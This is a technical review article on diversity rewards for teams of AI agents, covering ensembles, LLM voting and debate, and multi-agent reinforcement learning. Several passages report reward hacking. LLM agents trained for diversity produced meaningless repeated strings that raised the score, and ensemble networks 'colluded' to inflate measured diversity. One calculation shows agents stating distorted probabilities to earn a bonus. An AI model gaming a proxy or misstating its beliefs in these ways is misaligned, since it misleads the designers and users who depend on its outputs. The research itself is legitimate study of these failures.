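# Rewarding diversity among cooperating AI agents

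## What it means for cooperating AI agents to collapse into agreement

Cooperating AI agents collapse into agreement when the differences between their answers or their reasoning disappear, whether or not their shared answer is right. Most reasons for using several agents instead of one depend on those differences. Voting corrects a mistake only if enough agents avoid it, and a search with several agents explores more possibilities only if they look in different places. One response is a diversity reward, a term added to the training reward that increases when an agent, or a single output, differs from others.

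### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a trained model that takes actions or writes answers. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, usually a neural network. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands. A language model's action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its policy assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question in different ways.

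Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero this way, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following the required format (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

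DeepSeek's training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The answer's "advantage" then sets how strongly training reinforces or suppresses it:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

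Suppose a group has one right answer and three wrong ones, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The method also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference model. DeepSeek used groups of 16 for R1-Zero.

If the reward depends only on correctness, two right answers receive the same advantage whether they use the same method or different ones. Adding a diversity reward makes the total r + λd, where r is the correctness reward, d measures how much the answer differs from others, and λ is a weight the designer picks.

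### How copies of one model work as a team

Several agents can come from a single language model. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent by its underlying model, prompt or persona, method of sampling words, and available tools. Copies with different prompts therefore count as separate agents even though they share every parameter. A model that rereads and corrects its own draft is still one agent under the definition in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), because all its decisions happen in a single loop.

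In the simplest team, the agents answer independently and then vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a version of this for one model, which samples several lines of reasoning, discards everything but the final answers, and keeps the most common one. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero averaged 77.9% with single answers and reached 86.7% with this kind of vote.

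In a debate, the agents also read each other's work. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, asked two copies of a model how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly calculated 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total. The other got lost in trial and error and answered 225. Each then received the other's solution and a request to update its own. The first kept its answer of 595. The second corrected its number of rubies but got the number of emeralds wrong and answered 560. After another exchange, both answered 595.

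In the larger tests, three agents debating for two rounds solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On grade-school word problems, debate beat voting by only four points, about the margin of error. The agents were meant to converge, but prompts that made them hold on to their own solutions, and so debate longer, led to better final answers.

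Shared drafting suits work that ends in a document. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), agents with assigned roles, such as a skeptic, discuss a research area over several turns, and an "editor" agent turns the discussion into one research proposal without a vote. Ideas that the agents dropped along the way are missing from the proposal, and its readers cannot tell that they were ever raised.

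### Why a team needs differences, and when they hurt

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one gives no information about the others, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single agent. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%). If the three always err together, the second and third votes only repeat the first, and the majority is right 70% of the time.

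This is the smallest case of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, the group's accuracy instead falls toward zero as it grows. Three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 35.2% of the time (6.4% with all three right, 28.8% with exactly two). If they always erred together, the majority would be right 40% of the time, so making these agents more different without making each one more accurate makes the team worse.

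Even good agents can disagree in ways that make their majority vote less accurate than a single agent. Three agents that are each 70% accurate make 30 errors apiece per hundred questions. If no two of them err on the same question, the majority is always right. But if the 90 errors fall in pairs, with exactly two agents wrong on each of 45 questions, the majority is right only 55% of the time. The agents often disagree in both cases, so a reward that simply counted disagreements would encourage both.

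The number of possible answers matters too. If the three 40% agents face an open question and their wrong answers never coincide, two wrong agents can no longer outvote a right one. With ties broken at random, the team is right 49.6% of the time, so differences in the agents' errors help a vote even when each agent is right less than half the time.

Some teams don't need to vote because an external check, such as running tests on a program, can identify a correct answer. The usual measure for these teams is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the answers are independent, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that each answer is correct. The three 40% agents have a pass@3 of 78.4% if they err independently and 40% if they err together (the match with the earlier 78.4% is a coincidence). Independence therefore nearly doubles these agents' success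 rate when a reliable checker is available, although it lowers their success rate in a yes-or-no vote.

In practice, researchers estimate pass@k from more than k samples, using a formula from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. With 3 correct samples out of 10, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

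Copies of one model fall between the two extremes of the voting example. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) treats their answers to a given question as independent draws from the same set of probabilities. Adding voters therefore makes the model's most probable answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. With many voters, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the most probable answer is right. On this account, voting helped R1-Zero because on some problems the model often erred but still gave the right answer more often than any other.

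Fortuna and Bertalanič's own tests, on 13 small open models, showed how little a vote can gain. On grade-school mathematics a single agent was right 34.3% of the time and pass@30 was 54.4%, yet voting captured almost none of the difference. (They asked for the answer before the explanation, which keeps such scores low.)

### Three things that look like agreement

Agents can agree because they have converged on the right answer. The treasure-chest debate ended this way, and a reward for continuing to disagree would have rewarded one of the two agents for keeping a wrong answer. Du and colleagues also recorded cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, so converging does not always mean adopting an answer that one agent already had.

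Someone without the answer key can't tell convergence on a wrong answer from convergence on a right one. Agents can converge on a wrong answer without communicating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models showed more of this overlap. The tendency to be wrong on the same questions is called error correlation.

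*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how a majority vote can fail when models make the same mistakes. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because identifying the best one requires the answer key. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the vote often missed the right answer because the models that failed tended to choose the same tempting option.

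Other tasks, such as suggesting research ideas, names or metaphors, have many good answers, so agreement means a loss of variety. Each reply may be fine alone, and the problem appears only when someone looks at the whole set. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and saw the replies fall into two groups, one around a river and the other around a weaver. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies, but the rest used many other images, and the researchers found no support for the two-group description. They also pointed out that nobody had collected human answers for comparison, so although the models clearly share a favorite, it is less certain how unusual that makes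 them.

A team of agents may need diverse ideas and agreement at different times. Agents designing an experiment benefit from many proposals at the start, but at the end they have to choose one to run. A low diversity score at the end is therefore not evidence of a fault unless the agents dropped the alternatives before evaluating them.

### Where a reward can look for difference

A diversity reward has to specify which differences between agents it measures, because agents that give the same answer can still differ in their beliefs, the probabilities they assign to the possible answers. For example, two agents may both answer 595 to the treasure-chest problem, but one may give that answer a probability of 95% and the other 55%. This difference is belief diversity, and it could reflect separate evidence or merely a different degree of confidence.

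When agents act over many steps, it is natural to look for differences in their actions. Two players in a game may take different routes, or one software agent may search the documentation while another runs the code. Some of these differences divide the work, but others only add unnecessary steps.

Agents have the most room to differ in their reasoning texts, whether or not the differences are useful. One agent might calculate the number of rubies, then the number of emeralds, then add. Another might first write the total as four times the number of diamonds minus 105, then substitute 175 for the number of diamonds. This is approach diversity, a difference in the strategy used to solve the problem. If the second agent only rewrote the first agent's steps in other words or symbols, that would be surface diversity. Many scores compare texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers designed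 to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and these scores can fail to distinguish the two kinds of diversity.

When a reward measures something other than what its designers want, AI agents can raise the reward without doing what the designers intended. This is reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as optimization that raises a stand-in for the real goal while results on the real goal get worse. For a diversity reward, the stand-in is a difference score and the real goal is a better vote, a wider search or a richer set of ideas.

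In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of language-model agents talk for hundreds of rounds. The range of meanings stayed narrow while the vocabulary kept growing. Of the 13 remedies they tried, only GRPO training with a reward for diversity produced a statistically significant increase in the difference between separate conversations. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found conversations that had decayed into repetitive and often meaningless strings. The measured distance between conversations had grown because each one repeated a different string.

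The main question is whether rewarding agents for being different produces variety that helps the team or only differences that raise the diversity score. A higher score can't distinguish between these outcomes, because both raise it.

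## 1995 to 2005: disagreement in ensembles of predictors

Diversity rewards date back to research on ensembles in the 1990s. An ensemble is a group of trained models that answer the same question, and a fixed rule, such as averaging or voting, combines their answers into one. At the time, the members were mostly small neural networks or decision trees. They did not communicate, and many predicted numbers, so researchers could calculate exactly how disagreement among them affected the group's error.

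### Disagreement and the error of an average

Suppose several models predict a number whose true value is t. Model i predicts fᵢ, and the ensemble predicts the average, f̄. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, a conference paper that appeared in print in 1995, showed that

(f̄ − t)² = average of (fᵢ − t)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The right side is the average squared error of the individual models minus their average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. The proof starts by writing fᵢ − t as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t), squaring it, and averaging over the models. The cross term 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − t) averages to zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the equation above.

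If the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13, their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The ensemble predicts 10.5, and each model is 2.5 away from that, so the ambiguity is 2.5² = 6.25. The ensemble's squared error is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, far less than either model's.

Now suppose the models predict 5 and 16. Their squared errors are 25 and 36, which average 30.5, and the ambiguity is 5.5² = 30.25. The ensemble still predicts 10.5, so its squared error is still 0.25. The ambiguity is almost five times larger, but the ensemble is no more accurate because the models' average squared error grew by the same amount as the ambiguity.

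Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but added that the networks' individual errors must not increase. Their own experiment showed that this condition is hard to meet. They trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple function and withheld a different set of examples from each network to make them disagree more. Withholding 40 examples from each network left the ensemble's error the same as withholding none. In other set-ups, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

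Krogh and Vedelsby had more success using disagreement to choose training data. Calculating the ambiguity does not require knowing the true value, and the average individual error cannot be smaller than the ambiguity, since the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative. Strong disagreement therefore guarantees that some models are wrong, but models that agree may all be wrong too. Krogh and Vedelsby repeatedly drew 800 random inputs, picked the one on which the networks disagreed most, and added it to the training set with its correct answer. Ensembles trained this way made smaller errors than ensembles trained on random examples. The disagreement was informative partly because the networks were not rewarded for disagreeing.

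### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, described an early form of diversity reward. Ordinarily each network learns by reducing its own error, ½(fᵢ − t)². In negative correlation learning, the networks train at the same time and each one also reduces λpᵢ, where λ is a weight and the penalty pᵢ is

pᵢ = (fᵢ − f̄) × (sum of fⱼ − f̄ over all the other networks j)

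The penalty looks as if it compares a network with its peers, and it is meant to push their errors in opposite directions. But all the deviations from f̄ add up to zero, so the deviations of the other networks must add up to −(fᵢ − f̄). The penalty is therefore always

pᵢ = −(fᵢ − f̄)²

For example, if three networks predict 8, 9 and 13, the mean is 10 and the deviations are −2, −1 and 3. The penalty for the network that predicts 8 is −2 × (−1 + 3) = −4, which is the negative of its squared distance from the mean. Lowering the penalty means increasing that distance, so each network is rewarded for predicting far from the mean.

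During training, each network's prediction moves in the direction opposite to

(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄) = (1 − λ)(fᵢ − t) + λ(f̄ − t)

The right-hand form shows that each network corrects only its own error at λ = 0 and only the ensemble's error at λ = 1. In the example where the networks predict 8 and 13 and the truth is 10, setting λ = 0 moves the prediction of 8 up, toward the truth. Setting λ = 1 moves it down, away from the truth, because the ensemble's prediction of 10.5 is too high. The direction changes at λ = 0.8.

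Liu's original derivation of this rule treated f̄ as a constant independent of fᵢ, but then relied on deviations from f̄ adding up to zero, which is true of a mean but not of a constant. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, pointed out the inconsistency and showed that the rule was still valid, because it follows from reducing the average individual error minus λ times the ambiguity. They also found an upper limit for λ. With M networks of a common type, training has no minimum to converge to once λ reaches M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two networks and about 1.09 for twelve. In their tests, the networks' parameters grew without limit near or below that point, at almost the same value of λ on three data sets.

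Below the limit, negative correlation learning often worked. In one test, networks trained on several thousand compounds had to predict a chemical property of 691 others. Twelve networks trained with λ at about 0.92 had a mean squared error of 0.587, compared with 0.769 for twelve networks trained separately. On house prices in Boston, however, the method did significantly worse than two standard ways of building ensembles: bagging, which trains each member on a different random sample of the data, and boosting, which trains each new member to concentrate on the mistakes of earlier ones. The gain over separate training was largest for big ensembles of very simple networks, and it shrank as Brown and colleagues made the networks more complex.

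### Spread that cancels out

At λ = 1 the reward for distance exactly offsets the individual errors, so training does not favor predictions of 8 and 13 over predictions of 5 and 16. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* explains that the ensemble then trains as if it were one large network, with nothing to keep it from fitting the noise in its training data.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that networks trained this way drift toward the 5-and-16 pattern. In what they call learner collusion, some networks shift their predictions up and others down, which increases the measured diversity without changing the average. To test for this in ensembles that predicted numbers, they subtracted from each network's predictions its average difference from the ensemble's predictions.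 This left the ensemble's predictions unchanged but typically removed about half of the measured diversity at λ = 1. Removing a few networks at random also raised the error sharply, because the remaining shifts no longer canceled.

Shifts that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new data, so the jointly trained ensembles did worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, five networks trained separately classified 68.1% of test images correctly, compared with 62.7% for five trained to reduce only their joint error. Separate training did better with all eight types of network that Jeffares and colleagues tried. Performance usually suffered only as λ approached 1, which is consistent with Brown and colleagues' success at lower values.

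When λ is above 1, spreading the predictions apart is enough to improve the combined score. With λ = 1.1, predictions of 8 and 13 score 6.5 − 1.1 × 6.25 = −0.375, where lower is better. Predictions of 5 and 16 score −2.775, and predictions of 0 and 21 score −10.775. Jeffares and colleagues proved that for any loss that can grow without limit, the combined score has no lowest value when λ is above 1, so training can always improve it by making the predictions more extreme.

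### What a diversity bonus does to stated beliefs

The same bonus has a predictable effect on agents that state probabilities. The calculation below is not from the ensemble literature, but it uses the same squared error and squared distance, and it also holds the group's average fixed for simplicity.

Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability p and states a probability x. Its squared error is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. The error it should expect is

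p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when x = p, so an agent scored by squared error alone does best by stating its real belief. Now add a bonus of λ(x − m)², where m is the average probability stated by the agent's peers. The agent does best by minimizing

(x − p)² − λ(x − m)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − p) = λ(x − m), and therefore

x = p + λ(p − m)/(1 − λ)

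for any λ below 1, as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, a belief of 0.7 and a peer average of 0.6, the agent does best by stating 0.725. At λ = 0.5 it would state 0.8, and at λ = 0.8 the formula gives 1.1, so it would claim to be certain.

The agent has learned nothing new in any of these cases. It exaggerates any existing difference between its belief and its peers' average, and if there was no difference (p = m), the bonus creates none. A measure of belief diversity based on stated probabilities would still rise. At λ = 0.2, the squared distance from the peers' average grows from 0.01 to about 0.0156, an increase of 56%.

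If the peers earn the bonus too, each agent's exaggeration leads the others to exaggerate more. Suppose two agents have beliefs of 0.7 and 0.6, λ = 0.2, and each responds to what the other states. Their statements settle at about 0.733 and 0.567. The average is still 0.65, as it would be with honest statements, but the ambiguity is almost three times as large. The distortion cancels out when the two forecasts are averaged, but it remains for anyone who relies on only one of them.

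### Why disagreement says little about a vote

The ambiguity equation applies to averages of numbers, but many ensembles choose among categories by majority vote. By 2003, researchers had proposed many ways to measure diversity in such ensembles, and Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten of them in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*. One, the entropy measure, is highest when the members split as evenly as possible between right and wrong. In an ensemble of three, it is at its maximum of 1 if two members are always right and one is always wrong, or if one is always right and two are always wrong. The majority is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second.

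Kuncheva and Whitaker then tested whether the measures could predict how much a vote would improve on the best single member. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking ensembles by diversity gives the same order as ranking them by improvement, −1 when it gives the opposite order, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. In simulated ensembles whose members were equally accurate and equally dependent on one another, the correlations were above 0.93 in absolute value. When they instead listed every way in which three members could each be right on 18 of 30 questions, most of the correlations fell to about 0.52. In one of these ensembles, the majority was right on only 17 questions even though the members' errors were negatively correlated, which should help a vote.

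The relationship was even weaker on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten measurements of breast tumors among three classifiers in every possible way (within certain sizes) and obtained 14,700 ensembles. The correlations between diversity and the improvement from voting ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value, which they judged too low to be useful for prediction. The improvements were small, and they suggested that the diversity measures might work better when the improvements are larger. But most practical choices between ensembles also involve small improvements.

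A related study by Shipp and Kuncheva found that only two of the ten measures correlated reasonably well with majority voting. One was the double-fault measure, the share of questions that two members both get wrong. This measure improves when the members become more accurate, even if they don't become more different, so its success is little evidence that diversity matters. But it comes closer to capturing error correlation, which should be low for voting to work well. In *CORE*, Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026) also aim for low error correlation, by training language models together to make complementary errors.

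Wood, Mu and colleagues later proved in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) that no measure of disagreement could have solved the problem on its own. If three agents vote yes, yes and no, and the right answer is yes, the majority does better than the average agent, because the majority is right and only two thirds of the agents are. If the right answer is no, the majority does worse, because it is wrong while one third of the agents are right. Any measure of disagreement based on the votes is the same in both cases. They showed that this holds for every rule for combining answers when the score counts only whether an answer is right or wrong. A reward for disagreeing votes is therefore not guaranteed to help a majority vote unless it also takes the correct answers into account.

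For scores that depend on how far off a prediction is, they extended the ambiguity equation well beyond squared error:

expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the part of the error that no model could avoid. Bias measures how far a model's typical prediction is from the best possible one, and variance measures how much its predictions change when it trains on different data. The equation holds only if the method of combining predictions matches the score. For squared error, this method is the ordinary average, and for cross-entropy, the usual score for predicted probabilities, it is a normalized geometric mean. The equation always subtracts diversity, but more diversity reduces the error only if bias and variance stay the same. Wood and colleagues therefore describe diversity as one side of a trade-off and argue against maximizing it.

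### Diverse problem solvers

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for diversity in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. Their agents search for the best solution to a problem, and each can improve some solutions but gets stuck on others. In a group, the agents take over from one another until none of them can improve the current solution.

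To see how the theorem works, suppose there are three solutions, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. A type A agent can improve the 1-point solution to the 3-point solution but gets stuck on the 2-point solution. A type B agent can improve the 2-point solution to the 3-point solution but gets stuck on the 1-point solution. If all three starting points are equally likely, type A averages 2.67 points and type B averages 2.33. In a large crowd made up equally of both types, the ten best agents are all type A, so as a group they still get stuck on the 2-point solution and average 2.67. Ten randomly chosen agents include both types 99.8% of the time, and then they always reach 3 points.

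Hong and Page proved a general version. They assumed that no agent finds the best solution from every starting point, that every other solution can be improved by at least one type of agent, and that a single type has the highest average score. Under these assumptions, a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals if the groups and the crowd they are drawn from are large enough.

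In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial. It assumes that the agent copied to form the "best" group sometimes gets stuck, and that the random group, which eventually includes every type of agent, never does. Hong and Page had also run simulations in which random groups still won when the best agents were not all identical. Thompson attributed that result to randomness rather than diversity.

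Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and argued that the dispute depends on how one measures a group's diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues reran the simulations on less random problems, where similar solutions have similar values, and found that groups of the best agents could do better than random groups. Singer answers Thompson's point about the simulations, but the theorem still depends as much on its assumptions, and Grim and colleagues' results limit how far the simulations generalize.

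Researchers still cite Hong and Page in work on language-model teams. For example, *CURIOUSTOGETHER* (Borah, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) cites them in arguing that curiosity helps communities challenge and refine knowledge. Hong and Page's theorem covers a narrower case, in which every agent can reliably tell which of two solutions is better, so it is more relevant to teams with an external check than to teams that vote. Copies of one language model also differ from the theorem's identical agents, because random sampling lets one copy succeed where another gets stuck.

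### Why larger networks gained less

The ensembles of the 1990s had weak members that made many mistakes that disagreement could cancel. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether rewarding diversity also works for larger networks. They trained 574 ensembles to classify images, using four terms that could reward or penalize diversity. Rewarding it improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%.

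Penalizing diversity had roughly the reverse effect. It harmed 56% of the small-network ensembles, while 74% of the large-network ensembles did no worse. On ImageNet, ensembles of three networks classified 71.5% of images correctly with ordinary training, 70.2% with a strong reward for diversity and 71.4% with a mild penalty.

Abe and colleagues attribute this to large networks usually being both right and confident. If two networks each give the correct category a probability of 99%, they can be made to differ much only by making at least one less confident in the right answer. Lowering one to 79% reduces the average to 89%. A reward could avoid this only by acting on the questions that the networks would otherwise get wrong, and nothing in these rewards identified those questions. The researchers found that ordinary ensembles already correctly classified most of the images on which the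 reward had increased disagreement most.

Large networks that predicted numbers could still benefit from the reward, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Variety also helped slightly when it didn't make the individual networks less accurate, as when Abe and colleagues combined networks of different designs but about equal accuracy. But in more than 1,000 such combinations, they gained far more by choosing more accurate networks, even though the most accurate ones made nearly identical predictions.

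## 2018 to 2023: paying reinforcement-learning teammates to behave differently

Members of an ensemble all answer the same question, so differences among them help mainly by canceling errors. Agents that act in a shared environment can also divide the work. A soccer team does better if one player passes, another shoots and a third draws defenders away than if all three chase the ball. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers used diversity rewards to make teammates take on different roles, and to create varied practice partners for an agent that would later have to work with unfamiliar ones.

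### Why teammates act alike

In many teams of reinforcement-learning agents, all the agents share one neural network. This speeds up training, because there are fewer parameters to learn and every agent's experience improves the whole team. But the network produces similar outputs from similar inputs, so agents in similar situations choose similar actions. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrated this with a football simulation in which teammates competed with one another for the ball. The standard methods examined in the paper already gave the network each agent's number as an extra input, which allows agents to behave differently but doesn't reward them for doing so.

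Agents with separate networks can learn to behave alike too. *The Emergence of Individuality* (Jiang and Lu, 2020) describes two cameras that earn a shared point for each target they capture. One target is close and slow, and the other is harder to reach. Both cameras learn to go after the easy target because that raises the shared reward fastest. They then rarely try anything that would lead to the harder one, so training settles on a policy that leaves it uncovered.

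### Rewarding behavior that identifies its source

The bonuses that researchers developed for teammates resemble an earlier one for a single agent. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, wanted simulated robots to learn varied movements without any task reward. At the start of each episode they drew a number z at random and gave it to the policy as an input. They called the policy's behavior for a particular z a skill. A second network, the discriminator, received the robot's current state s and estimated the probability q(z|s) that skill z had led there. The robot's reward at each step was

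log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z in the first place. The reward is positive when the state makes the skill easier to guess than it would be by chance.

Averaged over many steps, this reward is an estimate (never too high) of the mutual information between skills and states:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill is running before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The discriminator used states because some differences in action, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that does not move, have no visible effect. Eysenbach and colleagues also rewarded random actions, because a skill that acts randomly can remain identifiable only if it stays well away from the states other skills visit.

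A simulated "half-cheetah" learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. In several standard tasks, at least one skill solved the task even though training had never included its reward. When Eysenbach and colleagues trained the best skill further on the real reward, it learned faster than a network trained from scratch. They warned that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different, and they used the reward for randomness to address this problem.

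A designer can use the same bonus in a team by replacing the skill with the agent's identity. Suppose there are four agents, and a classifier predicts from an agent's observation which of the four it is. Chance gives a probability of 0.25, so the bonus is log(q/0.25), where q is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct agent. The bonus is 0 at q = 0.25, about 0.69 at q = 0.5, and about 1.36 at q = 0.97. It cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.39.

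The agents can earn a bonus of 1.36, which is 98% of the maximum, by walking to four different corners and standing there, because their surroundings reveal which agent is which. Taking up four useful roles could then add only 0.03, so almost all of the incentive to divide the labor would have to come from the task reward. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes a similar point about single agents, using two sets of skills that have equal mutual information even though one explores much better.

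### From separate places to separate jobs

Standing in different corners can still be a useful first step if there is something to do in each corner. Jiang and Lu gave agent i the reward

r + αp(i|oᵢ)

where r is the team's reward, oᵢ is what the agent observes, p(i|oᵢ) is the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct agent, and α is a weight. The bonus uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm, so it ranges from 0 to α at each step. The classifier trains on the agents' recent observations, labeled with their numbers. If one agent happens to visit the left side more often, the classifier learns to associate the left side with that agent, which then earns more by going there, and its observations become even easier to recognize.

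This feedback can only amplify a difference that already exists, so Jiang and Lu added two terms to the classifier's training. One makes its predictions similar for observations that the same agent made a few steps apart, and the other makes them more confident. When all the agents in one game started with identical networks, the bonus became much less effective without these terms, but with them it worked almost as well as before.

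In that game, Pac-Men, four agents start in the center of a maze and earn a team reward for eating dots in the surrounding rooms. With a standard training method, three of the four went to the same room. With the bonus and both extra terms, each agent went to a different room and the team ate more dots.

Firefighters required agents to do different jobs as well as go to different places. Four agents started beside a fire and shared a tank with four units of water, each enough to put out one burning square. Standard agents put out four squares and then had no water left. With the bonus, two agents went to a river to pump water while the other two fought fires in different areas. The bonus was no larger for pumping than for standing idle by the river, so the team's reward must have led the agents to pump. But the bonus was large enough to make the agents spread out, since each could earn up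 to 4 points from it over the 20 steps of a game (before discounting), as much as from putting out four squares.

In Pac-Men, when α, the weight on the bonus, was too large, agents concentrated on being recognizable and collected less of the team's reward. For two larger games, a battle between 20 agents and 12 enemies and a football match with ten players a side, Jiang and Lu used a small α and reduced it to zero during training. Agents were therefore rewarded for behaving differently early on, but only for the team's results by the end.

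They also identified cases in which the bonus is useless. If every agent sees the whole field, their observations are identical and the classifier cannot tell them apart. If the observation includes the agent's own number, the classifier can identify each agent perfectly from that number, so all of them receive the full bonus even if they behave identically.

### Limiting how far teammates diverge

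Li and colleagues based their bonus on an agent's whole trajectory τ, the sequence of its observations and actions. They aimed to increase the mutual information between the trajectory and the agent's identity,

I(τ; id) = average of log [p(τ|id) / p(τ)]

Because a trajectory unfolds step by step, this splits into a sum. Apart from a term for the starting position, which the agents do not control, each step contributes

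log [p(a|τ, id) / p(a|τ)] + log [p(o′|τ, a, id) / p(o′|τ, a)]

where a is the action, o′ is the next observation, and τ is the trajectory so far. The left term is large when an agent takes an action that is more typical of that agent than of the team. The right term is large when the agent reaches an observation that is more typical of it than of the others. Li and colleagues estimated both terms with neural networks, weighted them, and added the result to the team's reward.

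They combined this bonus with a change to the network. Each agent rated its possible actions by how much future reward they should bring, and this rating was the sum of a part common to the whole team and a part of its own:

Qᵢ = Q(shared) + Qᵢ(individual)

Training penalized the absolute size of the individual part, so an agent departed from the common ratings only where the extra reward outweighed the penalty. In a version of Pac-Men with corridors of different lengths, the individual parts had the most influence in the center and the corridors, where the agents had to split up. The shared part dominated inside the rooms, where every agent had the same job, finding dots.

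This method did better than four others, including Jiang and Lu's, in three attacking scenarios from the football simulator. It also did best in four of the hardest battles in a test based on the video game StarCraft II. In one of them, six fighters faced 24 enemies and would have lost a direct fight. One fighter learned to lure most of the enemies away and die, while its teammates destroyed the few that stayed behind. In two easier battles the method did about as well as the others, and Li and colleagues suggested that those battles call for agents that all behave the same way.

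Li and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. In a football scenario, removing any part of the bonus made the team noticeably worse. Without the penalty on individual ratings, the agents' performance fell to about the level of an older exploration method in football, and to about the level of a standard method with no diversity reward in the battle against 24 enemies. Li and colleagues concluded that unlimited diversity harms cooperation.

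Diversity rewards suited these games because a team that stayed together missed dots, fires or goals. Later work, including *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025), studied when a team task rewards differences between agents. Other researchers replaced the mutual-information bonus. Li and Zhu's Trajectory Entropy Exploration, for example, instead estimates how widely trajectories spread.

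### Practice partners for meeting strangers

In work on cooperation with strangers, the varied agents serve as practice partners for another agent, which will later have to work with people or programs it has never met. Researchers call this later task zero-shot coordination. The practice partners do not have to form a good team with one another.

Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell one another about colors and numbers as they try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of 0. Good players rely on conventions, such as treating a color hint as a signal to play a card.

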